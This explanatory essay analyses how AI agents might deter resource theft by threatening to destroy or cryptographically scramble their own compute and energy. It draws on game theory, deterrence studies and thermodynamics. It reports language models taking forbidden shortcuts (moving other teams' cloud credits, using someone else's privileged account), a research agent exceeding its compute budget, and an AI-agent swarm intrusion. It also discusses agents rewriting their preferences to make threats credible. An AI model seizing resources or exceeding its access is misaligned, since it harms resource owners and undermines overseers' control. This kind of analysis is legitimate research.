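# Destroying or scrambling one's own resources to deter theft between AI agents

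## The theft problem and the game it creates

An AI agent that runs on its own hardware has computational resources that another agent could use: processors, stored electricity, the contents of its memory (including trained model weights) and the processing time these make possible. A stronger agent may be able to take these resources by force or by breaking into the machines. One proposed deterrent is for the weaker agent to announce that, if attacked, it will destroy its resources, making them permanently useless to everyone, or scramble them, making them useless to anyone without a secret key. The hope is that a thief who expects to capture nothing of value will not attack.

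A small case shows the problem. One agent, the Defender, controls a hall of processors, a bank of charged batteries and some disks of data, together worth 100 units to whoever holds them. A second agent, the Attacker, has better intrusion tools and would win control of the hall nine times in ten if it tried. The attempt would cost it 5 units. No police force or court protects the Defender. As things stand, the Attacker expects to gain 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85 units from an attack and nothing from staying away, so it attacks. (These figures are an invented illustration, as are the later calculations that build on them.)

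### Why agents would want each other's computers

The case assumes that the Attacker wants more computing capacity. The best-known argument that it would, almost regardless of its goals, comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). The paper identifies "drives" that make even AI systems with harmless goals dangerous unless someone designs them carefully. A drive here is a tendency that follows from having goals at all. An agent will act on it unless its goals give it a reason not to.

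Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot that wants only to win as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its search for moves, and more money would buy chess books and tutors. The robot therefore acquires the subgoals of getting both, and breaking into computers or robbing banks would serve them. It also has reason to act early, because resources acquired early stay useful for longer and an early mover can shut others out. When someone else already owns the resources, Omohundro lists the ways to get them as "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, lists the resources worth having as space, time, free energy and matter.

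The same reasoning explains the Defender. A chess robot that loses its processors wins fewer games, so it has reason to harden its hardware, store its data redundantly, spread it over several places and guard against intrusion. An agent that threatens to wreck its own machines would therefore have to act against its self-protective drives to carry out the threat.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns Omohundro's informal argument into a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources, preserve them or produce new ones. Resources include machines and techniques as well as energy and matter. The agent's utility is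 the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it picks the feasible plan with the highest utility.

Now suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, meaning that every state of that region has the same utility for it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about whether such an agent will leave the region alone. They call an action "null" if it yields no new resources. They call a plan within a region a "cheap lunch" if it may need resources to start but never permanently loses any, and eventually yields new ones. In their example, building solar panels takes energy, which the panels later replace.

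- If a cheap lunch in the region needs only resources that some optimal plan leaves idle, then there is an optimal plan that includes a non-null action in the region.
- If the resources from the region make possible a plan elsewhere that beats anything the agent could do without them, then every optimal plan includes a non-null action there.
- The second result survives if the agent cares about the region a little. Let Δu be the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's utility. If the gain elsewhere exceeds Δu, the agent still does not leave the region alone.

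The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. In their model, trade is one of several ways to get resources out of a region, and an agent trades only as long as trade brings in more than taking by force. A sufficiently strong agent will therefore seize resources instead. This weakens the argument, made by some earlier writers, that intelligent machines would behave ethically because trade and cooperation are useful for almost any goal.

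Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which every region is a string of 0s, 1s and Xs, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the symbol into X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. The agent is indifferent to one region and wants as many 1s as possible in the others. If the others contain enough 0s at the start, every optimal plan burns all, or all but one, of the symbols in the region to which the agent is indifferent.

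A small addition would put a Defender into this world. If an inhabitant of the region turned its own symbols into X before the agent arrived, the agent would find nothing there to burn. In the terms of the theorems, seizure would become a null action, and the agent would lose its reason to come. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not consider this move. Their model has a single agent, and rivals appear only as parts of the environment that the agent can predict. They suggest competition over resources between similarly powerful agents as a subject for further work.

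The premise has drawn objections. A commenter on *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, an informal guide to the paper, argues that a toy model cannot prove a claim about real agents, but expects the result to hold in many such models. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, similarly criticizes the strong assumptions that Benson-Tilsen and Soares build into their environment. Tarsney's more general analysis finds "an element of truth" in the idea that agents seek power by default, but doubts that it predicts much, because without knowing an agent's goals one often cannot rank its options by how much power they give. Tarsney finds the idea more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The theft problem does not depend on the full thesis, however, because it arises as soon as one capable agent finds another's computers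 worth taking.

Existing systems also provide some evidence, though it concerns small stakes. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten language models seven realistic computing tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut that the rules forbade in most versions of the task. One shortcut was to move cloud credits out of another team's budget without approval, and another was to submit a job to the graphics processors under someone else's privileged account. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline when the experimenters blocked the official route, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This looks more like cutting corners under pressure than a general tendency to acquire resources.

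Outside that experiment, *RSIGym* (2026) describes an AI research agent that used model computing time outside its budget until the experimenters stopped the run. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents took part in a July 2026 attack on the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The attack was an intrusion rather than a theft of computing capacity, but such a theft would also require breaking in first.

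Even so, taking whatever it can may not be an agent's best choice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes having more options from acquiring resources. If an agent gains options without giving anything up and nothing else changes, the best result it can expect cannot get worse. But acquiring resources takes time, changes the agent's surroundings and may provoke responses that reduce the value of what it acquires. Deterrence means arranging such a response in advance and letting the other side know.

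### Deterrence by ruining the prize

Deterring an act means preventing it by making its expected result worse for the actor than not acting. Strategists usually distinguish two ways of doing this, and Rushby (2025), in *An introduction to deterrence by denial*, traces the distinction to Glenn Snyder's 1960 work. Deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt the aggressor, while deterrence by denial relies on the ability to "deny the other party any gains" from the move. Snyder was thinking of armies that block other armies from taking territory, and later definitions have stayed close to his example. Rushby quotes Michael Mazarr's definition, in which denial makes an action infeasible or unlikely to succeed.

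Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, define denial as frustrating the adversary's military power and distinguish four forms: eliminating the adversary's capabilities before use, stopping forces on their way to the target, degrading their performance in the fight, and reducing the effect of an attack after it has landed. Most familiar security measures for a data center, such as a hardened network or a locked door, are denial in this sense because they make a break-in less likely to succeed.

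When a Defender ruins its own resources, the Attacker keeps its full strength and gets in as easily as before, but finds less to take. This counts as denial under Snyder's original wording, and as a rather complete form of it, because the gains themselves disappear. It is a borderline case under the narrower definition that Zilincik and Sweijs use. Unlike a firewall, this defense also deprives the Defender of the resources.

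The usual reasons for preferring denial to punishment do not apply to destroying one's own resources. Rushby reports that Mazarr and Lawrence Freedman both regard denial as the more reliable strategy, Freedman because a defender who has to implement the threat gains control of the situation. Zilincik and Sweijs add that the means of denial stay useful for actual defence if deterrence fails. Both points hold for a firewall, which keeps protecting its owner during an attack, but not for a burnt-out processor. If the Attacker comes anyway, the Defender saves nothing by carrying out the threat. Its position then resembles that of a state deciding whether to retaliate after the war it hoped to avoid has begun.

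The threat also differs from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses that name for an arrangement in which states deter one another by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than their own.

### When an attack stops paying

In *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019), an aggressor does not attack if the benefit from winning multiplied by the probability of winning, minus the cost of fighting, is less than what it gets from the status quo. Denial lowers the probability of winning, and punishment raises the cost of fighting. Nakao's model treats the benefit as fixed, but a Defender can lower it by ruining the prize.

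Write R for the value of the resources, p for the chance that an attack succeeds, c for what the attack costs the Attacker, and d for the share of the resources that the Defender destroys or makes unusable when it carries out the threat. A successful Attacker then captures only (1 − d)R. If the status quo is worth nothing to it, an attack does not pay when

p(1 − d)R ≤ c.

Solving for d gives the smallest share that the Defender must threaten:

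d ≥ 1 − c/(pR).

For the hall, with R = 100, p = 0.9 and c = 5, this comes to 1 − 5/90, or about 94%. If the attack uses up 20 units instead of 5, the share falls to about 78%. If c is at least as large as pR, the Defender needs no threat, because the attack would not yield an expected profit anyway.

The Defender's other two options look demanding by comparison. Ordinary defence alone would have to cut the Attacker's chance of success from 90% to 5% to deter the 5-unit attack. Punishment alone would have to raise the Attacker's costs from 5 units to 90. The table gives the share the Defender must threaten for a few other values, again with R = 100.

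| Cost of attacking (c) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| 20 | 60% | 78% | 80% |
| 40 | 20% | 56% | 60% |

When attacks take few resources, the strength of the Attacker hardly matters. In the top row, deterring an Attacker that always wins takes a threat only five percentage points larger than deterring one that wins half the time. This is much of the reason the threat appeals to weak agents, who get little from conventional defence. In Nakao's model, each side's chance of victory depends on its force raised to a power greater than one, which gives the stronger side a disproportionate advantage. With Nakao's illustrative exponent of 3, a defender with half the aggressor's force wins one fight in nine, and a defender with a quarter of it wins one in 65. Nakao concludes that clearly inferior parties should spend nothing on denial and everything on punishment.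 But punishment requires some way of reaching what the aggressor values, and a weak agent may have none beyond destroying or scrambling the data on its own disks, which it can always reach.

Ordinary security still helps, mainly by raising the cost of an attack. In the table, moving down a column lowers the necessary share more than moving across a row. Trade also helps, which connects the condition to the result of Benson-Tilsen and Soares. If the Attacker earns s units from trading peacefully with the Defender and would lose them by attacking, the right-hand side of the condition becomes c + s. With s = 10 and the cost at its original 5 units, the necessary share drops from 94% to about 83%.

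The results are sensitive to the assumptions behind the condition. It assumes that both agents value the resources equally, but only the Attacker's valuation enters the calculation. If the hall is worth 200 units to the Attacker, the Defender must threaten 97% of it, and if it is worth 50, then 89%. Processors and electricity are probably worth about as much to one agent as to another. The Defender's own records may be valuable to it and nearly worthless to a thief, in which case threatening to erase them does little to deter theft. The condition also assumes that the Defender detects every attack in time to act, which no real alarm guarantees, and that it never mistakes something harmless for an attack.

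The condition also assumes that the Defender will certainly do what it threatened to do. This is harder to grant than it may seem.

### The threat as a two-move game

The simplest form of the theft problem is a sequential game, in which the players move in turn and each sees the earlier moves. First the Attacker chooses whether to attack the hall. If it does, the Defender notices at once and, without yet knowing whether the attack will succeed, chooses whether to destroy 95% of the hall or do nothing. The game has three possible endings. With the figures from the first case, the two agents can expect the following.

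| What happens | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| The Attacker leaves the hall alone | 0 | 100 |
| The Attacker attacks, the Defender does nothing | 85 | 10 |
| The Attacker attacks, the Defender destroys 95% | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The Defender's 10 units in the second row come from the one-in-ten chance that the attack fails and the Defender keeps everything. In the third row, the Defender has the same chance of keeping only the 5 units it left intact.

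The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction: work out what the player with the last move would choose, then work out the earlier move, assuming that the player making it foresees the later one. Here the Defender moves last. Once an attack is under way, it can expect 10 units if it does nothing and half a unit if it destroys the hall. If it cares only about the resources, it does nothing. The Attacker can foresee this, so it expects 85 units from attacking and zero from not attacking, and it attacks. The threat satisfies the base condition (95% is more than the necessary 94%), but it still fails because it is not credible, meaning that the Attacker has no reason to believe the Defender will carry it out.

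The outcome changes if the Defender can make a commitment, meaning a binding arrangement to act in a stated way later even when that is no longer in its interest. Suppose it installs a mechanism that destroys 95% of the hall whenever an attack begins, and that it cannot switch off. This removes the second row of the table. If the Attacker knows about the mechanism, it stays away, because attacking would lose it half a unit and staying away would lose it nothing. The Defender keeps its 100 units, so it is better off for having given up an option. This is a familiar result in games of this kind, and it is why commitment matters so much in them.

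The commitment can also be described as reversing the order of play. In Nakao's game, the Defender moves first by fixing its levels of denial and punishment, which the aggressor observes. If a fight breaks out, the punishment follows automatically, so the Defender never has to decide whether to carry it out. Nakao mentions Snyder's point that a threat of punishment is difficult to make credible, but doesn't model that difficulty. An agent that threatens to ruin its own resources has to find a way to turn the two-move game in the table into a game like Nakao's.

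An agent could also commit itself without a separate machine, by altering its own preferences. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro credited this observation to the researcher Carl Shulman. The agent would change its utility function to value retribution against anyone who harms it, even when it loses by retaliating, and then show the new function to the other agent. In the hall example, the altered Defender would have to value the thief's disappointment at more than the 9.5 units it expects to lose by destroying the hall. It would then prefer to destroy the hall when the moment came, and backward induction would favour the threat. This works only if the Attacker can inspect the Defender's preferences and be sure that the Defender will act on them.

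## The case for threatening destruction

An early version of the threat to destroy one's own resources appeared in a comment on Linksvayer's blog post *Energy encryption*. The post reported on a Singularity Summit talk in which Omohundro suggested that an agent could "encrypt" its energy so that an intruder could not use it. Linksvayer liked the phrase but thought encrypting energy seemed impossible. Gordon Mohr replied that the real need was to deter energy theft, and that a simpler defence would be enough: "a credible threat that you can and will destroy your energy store".

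Destroying resources is simpler than encrypting them because nobody has to undo it. Encrypted energy must stay recoverable by its owner, and Linksvayer found it especially fantastical that some remnant of the agent would recover it after the danger had passed. Linksvayer also compared the idea to prey that is poisonous or tastes bad, and would have preferred a defence that hurts the attacker, though Mohr's proposal works without doing so.

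Mohr later described a booby-trapped store, which explodes or dissipates unless someone supplies the disarming key. This resembles the mechanism that the Defender in the two-move game cannot switch off. Whether a real agent would carry out such a threat is a separate problem. For now, the question is how much the Defender can hope to keep if the traps work and the Attacker knows it.

### Shulman's bargain

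Shulman, whom Omohundro credited with the idea of altering one's own preferences, answered this with a numerical example in the discussion under Linksvayer's post. Shulman had in mind something like setting oil wells on fire before an enemy captures them. Traps would destroy 25% of the Defender's reserves, and the Attacker would lose the equivalent of another 5% in combat.

Suppose the Defender has 100 units in reserve and the Attacker is certain to win. If the Attacker attacks, the traps destroy 25 units and it captures the other 75. Fighting uses up 5 units, so it gains 70. The Defender can therefore offer it 71 units in return for survival. The Attacker gets one unit more than it would by fighting, and the Defender keeps 29 units instead of losing everything.

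The Defender would have to trap 95% of its reserves to prevent theft entirely, as in the earlier table, but trapping only a quarter of them can still save it 29 units.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. If conquest is certain, an attack brings the Attacker (1 − d)R − c. If the Defender keeps k units under a deal, the Attacker receives R − k. It accepts when

R − k ≥ (1 − d)R − c,

which gives

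k ≤ dR + c.

With Shulman's figures, the Defender can hope to keep at most 30 units. Without traps, the limit would be 5, the amount that the Attacker saves by not fighting. Each additional 1% of the reserves that the Defender can destroy raises the limit by one unit, until dR + c reaches R and the Attacker has no reason to attack. This is the earlier condition for full deterrence, with p = 1. A Defender that falls short of it may still protect part of what it has.

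### Why a deal can beat an attack

Political scientists use a similar argument to explain why most disputes between states do not end in war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war causes losses on both sides. Whatever the result, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand and avoiding those losses. The paper then tries to explain why states sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

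In Fearon's illustration, two parties have $100 to divide. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, so both would rather accept any split that gives each at least $31 than fight. More generally, suppose state A wins with probability p and war costs the two states cA and cB, measured as shares of the prize. If neither state likes or dislikes risk, both would rather accept any deal that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB than fight. The width of this bargaining range is cA + cB, the total cost of the war.

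Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the model to conflict between humans and AI systems with broadly human capabilities. It treats war as a "costly lottery" that destroys a share d of the resources. A side that wins with probability p expects to get p(1 − d) of the resources by fighting. Its share in a peaceful deal can range from that amount to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), a range of width d. (Goldstein gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is the smallest share the other side would accept.) If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% from fighting and could get between 40% and 60% in a deal.

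In these models, the destruction is a by-product of fighting. The Defender deliberately adds to it by setting traps, which gives the two agents more to gain from avoiding a fight. This remains true when conquest is uncertain. If the Attacker in Shulman's example wins nine times in ten, it expects 0.9 × 75 − 5 = 62.5 units from an attack, so the Defender can keep up to 37.5. The Defender expects 7.5 units from a fight and will not accept less, so the range is again 30 units wide, or dR + c.

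Fearon's result requires that the prize be divisible, that the sides do not enjoy gambling, and that they recognise there is one true probability of victory. Electricity and processing time can be divided into small amounts. For prizes that cannot be divided, Fearon mentions lotteries and taking turns, although Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that these work only if the sides can commit to the outcome.

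The requirement about probabilities is harder to meet. If both parties in Fearon's illustration are sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 satisfies both. In the theft problem, the Attacker and the Defender may also disagree about the traps. An Attacker that expects the traps to destroy only 10% of the reserves thinks an attack would bring it 85 units, so it turns down an offer of 71. The Defender wants the Attacker to believe the traps would destroy more, whether or not that is true, so an announcement proves little. A demonstration would be more convincing but might teach the Attacker how to disarm the traps.

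Fearon finds the same difficulty before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan's leaders knew more about their army's strength than the Russians did. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about it, and explaining the war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. Goldstein expects disagreements about strength to be especially common between humans and AI systems, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

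### Who gets the savings

Shulman's offer of 71 units gives the Defender nearly everything that the two sides save by not fighting, but the example does not require this split. If the Defender expects to lose all its reserves in a fight, it is also better off accepting a demand for 99 units. The threat makes any outcome between 0 and 30 units possible for the Defender, but does not determine which one the agents will agree on.

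In Powell's simplest model, the side that makes the offer keeps everything saved by not fighting. One state makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to a dissatisfied rival, who expects to get p(1 − d) by fighting. The state offers exactly that and keeps the rest. If the rival is certain to win, the rest is d, and adding the Attacker's separate loss from fighting gives the limit of dR + c. If the Attacker made the final offer instead, the same logic would leave the Defender with almost nothing.

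Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining rule in which each side's gain from a deal depends on its bargaining power, which stands for advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit. With Shulman's numbers, the rule gives the Defender 15 units if both agents have equal power and 3 if the Attacker has 90% of the power. The table shows the effect of different traps when R = 100, c = 5 and conquest is certain to succeed (own calculation).

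| Share the traps destroy | Attacker's gain from attacking | Most the Defender can keep | Defender's part with equal bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 70 | 30 | 15 |
| 50% | 45 | 55 | 27.5 |
| 75% | 20 | 80 | 40 |

*A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) gives a reason for more optimism. In its basic model, a potential aggressor decides at every moment whether to start a war, while the weaker side decides how much to pay it. The only equilibrium payoff for the aggressor that survives backward induction is what it would get from fighting immediately. If the weaker side pays a little more than that and then trims its payments, the aggressor still loses by starting a war as long as the remaining payments are worth more than fighting. By this reasoning, the Defender keeps the full 30 units.

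The result changes when the aggressor can threaten smaller harms. Schwarz and Sonin let the aggressor take a visible action that leads to war with some probability. In one equilibrium, it extracts almost everything the weaker side has to lose, even if war would hurt them both. Other equilibria exist, and some include occasional wars. Their historical example is Eon de Beaumont, a French diplomat in London who threatened to reveal Louis XV's secret preparations for an invasion of Britain. Full publication would have ruined Beaumont as well, so the king had little reason to take the threat seriously. Beaumont then published a pamphlet with small excerpts and hints, and obtained an allowance and permission to stay in England.

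An Attacker that could disable one rack of processors at a time might therefore extort payments even from a Defender with traps on 95% of its reserves. The Defender could copy the tactic by wiring each battery separately and burning one whenever the Attacker made a new demand. Schwarz and Sonin's model gives this option only to the aggressor, so it does not show which side would benefit more.

### Why the payment must be gradual

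In Shulman's deal, the Defender hands over its reserves "very gradually", with the ratios held steady. If it handed over all 71 units at once, it would still have 29, and no court would hold the Attacker to its promise. The Attacker would have good reason to attack again, because it would gain another 20.3 units if traps again destroyed a quarter and fighting again used up 5%.

In a gradual deal, the Attacker always does slightly better by waiting for payments than by attacking, until the reserves run out. For every 71 units the Defender hands over, it uses 29 itself, so the two agents run the reserves down together. When 90 units remain, the Attacker would get 63 by attacking and 63.9 from the remaining payments. When 50 remain, it would get 35 by attacking and 35.5 from the payments. The Defender therefore cannot save its 29 units for the end, because by then the Attacker would have no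 further payments to lose by attacking.

Each transfer to the Attacker must also be small. Just after the Attacker receives one, the Defender still holds units it has not yet used, which make an attack more tempting. With Shulman's thin margin, a transfer larger than about 3.3% of the remaining reserves would make an immediate attack the better choice. The traps must keep covering the same share of what is left. If the Defender handed over its trapped batteries first, and the traps then covered only 10% of the rest, an attack would be worth 85% of what remained and the deal would fail.

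Schwarz and Sonin prove more generally that where nobody can enforce promises, a continuous stream of payments can keep the peace when a single large payment cannot. They mention medieval cities that bought peace from stronger neighbours with yearly contributions. The method can fail if both sides dislike risk and the payments make the aggressor stronger.

It also requires a patient Attacker, because an attack delivers 70 units immediately, while the payments arrive over time. Suppose that the reserves run down by 10% a year and that the Attacker could use seized resources at once. If it values next year's units 2% less than this year's, it will demand about 84% of the reserves instead of 70%. If it values them 5% less, even a promise of all the reserves would not satisfy it. The Defender can reduce this problem by shortening the schedule, but then its reserves run out sooner.

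Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that a superintelligent AI would probably be patient, because backups would free it from a natural lifespan. This seems plausible for an agent with no serious competitors. But Omohundro argues that resources are worth more when an agent gets them early, which suggests that it would be less patient, particularly if rivals are growing at the same time.

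### Protection from a much stronger agent

Goldstein limits the bargaining model to AI systems whose power is roughly comparable to that of humans. A vastly stronger system could win with almost no losses and would have little reason to negotiate. In the formula for what the Defender can keep, the term c would shrink to almost nothing, but dR would not, because it depends on what the Defender can do to its own property and not on its strength in a fight. If the traps destroy 25% of the reserves, the Defender can still bargain for up to 25% of them, even with an Attacker that always wins and suffers no losses from the fighting itself.

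Mohseni's model also shows why this could matter. An AI that does not care about humans will leave them resources either because it depends on something they supply or because they can impose costs on it. Once it needs nothing from them, they can end up better off than before AI only if the cost they could impose, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources, is larger than the share of resources they would need to be better off. Mohseni therefore recommends preserving the ability to impose such costs, but warns that they may become trivial as the AI grows more productive. A threat to destroy the disputed resources may weaken less than most, because an Attacker that learns to get twice as much out of a processor also loses twice as much when that processor is destroyed. This helps only while the Attacker still wants those particular resources and has not found a way around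 the traps.

A weak party can also protect itself by producing little that is worth stealing. In one of Thompson's models, humans face an AI that they cannot punish or escape, and that has only one opportunity to take from them. If they produce a surplus, the AI takes it. If they produce only enough to live on, stealing is not worth the effort, so the AI either leaves them alone or, if trade discounted for the delay is worth at least as much to it, pays in advance for future goods. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. The method could protect work that a Defender has not yet done, if the Attacker wants that work. It does not protect existing processors and batteries, so the Defender would need traps or some other defence for those.

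The value of a partial threat also depends on how much the Defender needs. Suppose it needs 20 of its 100 units to keep running. Shulman's traps allow it to bargain for up to 30 units, which is enough if it gets at least two thirds of the savings. If it can expect only half of the savings, the traps would have to cover 35% of its reserves.

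## The case for scrambling with a key

Mohr suggested destruction as a simpler substitute for Omohundro's idea of scrambling resources with a key, which would let the Defender keep them. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) imagines a weak system that a stronger one may take over for its free energy (energy that can do useful work). The weak system collects ordered energy, such as starlight, and scrambles it in a way that only it knows how to undo. If the stronger system conquers it, the weak system throws away the key, and the conqueror gets nothing it can use. The stronger system therefore has a reason to trade instead. Omohundro called this "energy encryption". The abstract of the accompanying paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), lists it as a way of hiding resources that follows from the drive towards self-preservation.

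The talk did not explain how to encrypt energy, but Omohundro's later slides, *Complexity, Virtualization, and the Future of Cooperation*, give the physical idea. Energy is useful to an agent only if the agent knows where it is and what form it takes. The owner can therefore scramble it pseudorandomly, using a rule whose results look random but can be reversed with a key, so that the store looks like waste heat to a thief without the key.

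Tim Tyler, a commenter on Linksvayer's post, pointed out that squirrels already do something similar with nuts. But a rival squirrel can find buried nuts by digging up the whole lawn, while a scrambled store has to be useless even to a thief who searches all of it. Linksvayer later quoted an abstract that uses the phrase in a more modest engineering sense, for wireless chargers that vary the frequency of their power source chaotically so that only a receiver with the key can pick up the energy. This controls who receives power but does not stop someone from carrying off the power source.

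### Entropy and Landauer's limit

An ideal engine running between a litre of water at 80 °C and another at 20 °C could deliver about 12,000 joules of work before their temperatures became equal. Pouring them together instead gives two litres at 50 °C. The total energy is the same, but the engine no longer has a temperature difference to run on.

Entropy measures what changed by counting, on a logarithmic scale, how many arrangements of a system's parts are consistent with what an observer knows. Suppose an observer knows only that a row of 100 cells contains 50 hot ones and 50 cold ones. About 10^29 arrangements fit this description, so the entropy is about 96 bits. For an observer who knows the exact order of the same cells, only one arrangement fits, and the entropy is zero.

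Landauer's principle connects this kind of ignorance to energy. Resetting a cell that could be in either of two states to a fixed state takes at least kT ln 2 of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The reset turns two possible states into one, so the uncertainty must pass into the surroundings as heat.

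The process also works in reverse. *Quantum Coarse-Graining* (2016) credits Leo Szilard (1929) and Charles Bennett (1982) with observing that one can get work by letting a register of zeros become random. For example, if a box contains a single gas molecule, an agent who knows that the molecule is in the left half can push a piston into the empty right half without effort, then let the molecule drive it back out. This yields up to kT ln 2 of work, and afterwards the molecule could be anywhere in the box. An agent who did not know which half was empty would not know where to put the piston. *The thermodynamic meaning of negative entropy* (2010) gives the general rule that ℓ two-state cells in known states can yield ℓkT ln 2 of work, and that resetting ℓ random cells takes the same amount.

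The same store can therefore provide usable energy to its owner but only waste heat to a thief without the key. *Learning to erase quantum states* (Zhao, Zhang and Preskill, 2025) makes explicit that the energy needed to reset a system depends on the entropy that remains after accounting for what the agent has in its memory.

Computing power matters as well as knowledge. *Complexity-constrained quantum thermodynamics* (2024) considers agents that can carry out only a limited number of operations. The least work such an agent needs to reset a memory depends on the memory's "complexity entropy", which is how random it looks to an observer with limited computing power. *Universal Work Extraction from Individual Sequences by Finite-State Information Engines* (2026) gives a simple case, in which a machine with a finite number of internal states erases a tape of symbols. If the tape repeats itself,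 the machine can erase it with almost no work per symbol. If no such machine can compress the tape, erasing it takes as much work as erasing a random one, even if a definite rule produced every symbol. The Defender wants its scrambled store to look like this second tape to the thief.

### Hay's hot and cold cubes

Nick Hay described a way to do this in the discussion under Linksvayer's post. The owner divides a box of hot gas and a box of cold gas into cubes so small that measuring a cube's temperature would make it lukewarm. Hay suggested a cubic nanometre. The cubes start in a grid that can move them without using up energy, with the hot cubes on one side and the cold ones on the other. An encryption algorithm with a secret key then decides where each cube goes.

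The owner can run the algorithm backwards, separate the hot cubes from the cold ones and power an engine with the difference. A thief without the key effectively has a box of lukewarm gas. Measuring the cubes to find the hot ones would destroy the temperature differences the thief wanted to use.

The rearrangement must be reversible, meaning that each step can be undone from its result alone. It then erases no information, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum on the energy it uses. Another commenter, Arthur B., at first doubted that a cipher could work this way, but withdrew the objection after realising that reversible circuits can run ciphers that use the same key to encrypt and decrypt.

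Hay's cubes are not a practical design. At ordinary temperature and pressure, only about one cubic nanometre in forty contains a gas molecule, and without almost perfect insulation, neighbouring cubes this small would quickly reach the same temperature. Real stores of this kind might also be fragile. *Erasure of entanglement-locked energy in multi-cell quantum batteries through decoherence* (2026) models a battery that holds some of its energy in correlations between its cells, which operations on single cells cannot access. If noise destroys the correlations, this energy is permanently lost. Hay expected that better designs existed and described the general idea as a low-entropy system carefully encrypted to appear high-entropy.

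Arora, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Work Extraction*, prove a version of this general idea. Their battery is a row of 2n two-state cells, which one can write as a string of 0s and 1s. Each 1 in the second half of the string holds one unit of energy. The procedure has three steps:

1. The owner begins with n random bits followed by n zeros, so the second half holds no energy.
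2. The owner applies a pseudorandom permutation, a keyed rule that maps every possible string to a different one. The second half now contains a mixture of 0s and 1s, and the battery is charged.
3. To use the energy, the owner applies the inverse rule. The second half returns to zeros and releases at least n/4 units on average.

Without the key, no efficient method can distinguish the charged string from a completely random one, so no efficient method can extract significant work from it. A reversible operation on a completely random string only exchanges equally likely strings, so it cannot lower the average energy. If a thief had an efficient operation that lowered the energy of the charged string, anyone could tell the two kinds of string apart by applying it and measuring the energy, which would contradict the security of the permutation. Arora and colleagues mention the case of an adversary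 who has stolen the battery and still gets no work out of it.

The proof assumes that there are pseudorandom permutations that even quantum computers cannot break. The owner also needs some clean workspace, meaning extra cells that start and end at zero, and Arora and colleagues do not know whether the scheme could work without it. Their result answers a question posed in *Universal work extraction in quantum thermodynamics* (2025) by showing that, if such permutations exist, a store of free energy can look like a system in equilibrium to every efficient observer.

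### Why a short key can protect a large store

Suppose the Defender scrambles 10^23 two-state cells with a 256-bit key. The key allows only 2^256 arrangements, however many cells there are, so a thief who knows the algorithm is uncertain about at most 256 bits. The owner could get about 290 joules of work from the cells, and a thief with unlimited computing power could get all but about 7 × 10^−19 joules of that. *The decoupling approach to quantum information theory* (2010) likewise notes that a classically encrypted text in principle reveals a great deal about its contents unless the key is as long as the message. The security of a short key is computational, meaning that it depends on the thief being unable to carry out the necessary calculation.

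The thief could measure a few hundred cells, which would ruin them but leave nearly the whole store intact. It could then test keys on a computer until it found one that would have produced those measurements. If the cipher has no weakness, the thief has to try the keys one by one, and there are about 10^77 of them.

Mohr suggested that the comparison with encryption would be stronger if a thief could find the key only by using more energy than the key protects. This is easy to arrange (own calculation). Suppose each attempt uses only the energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature, which is far less than a real computer would use, and the thief finds the key after trying half the possibilities. Searching for a 78-bit key would then use more than 290 joules. Protecting as much energy as the sun radiates in a year would require a 183-bit key.

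A thief with a reversible computer could avoid Landauer's minimum energy use, but the search would still take time. A quantum computer would need only about the square root as many attempts, so the Defender would have to double the length of its key. Neither is much of a problem when adding bits to the key takes almost no resources.

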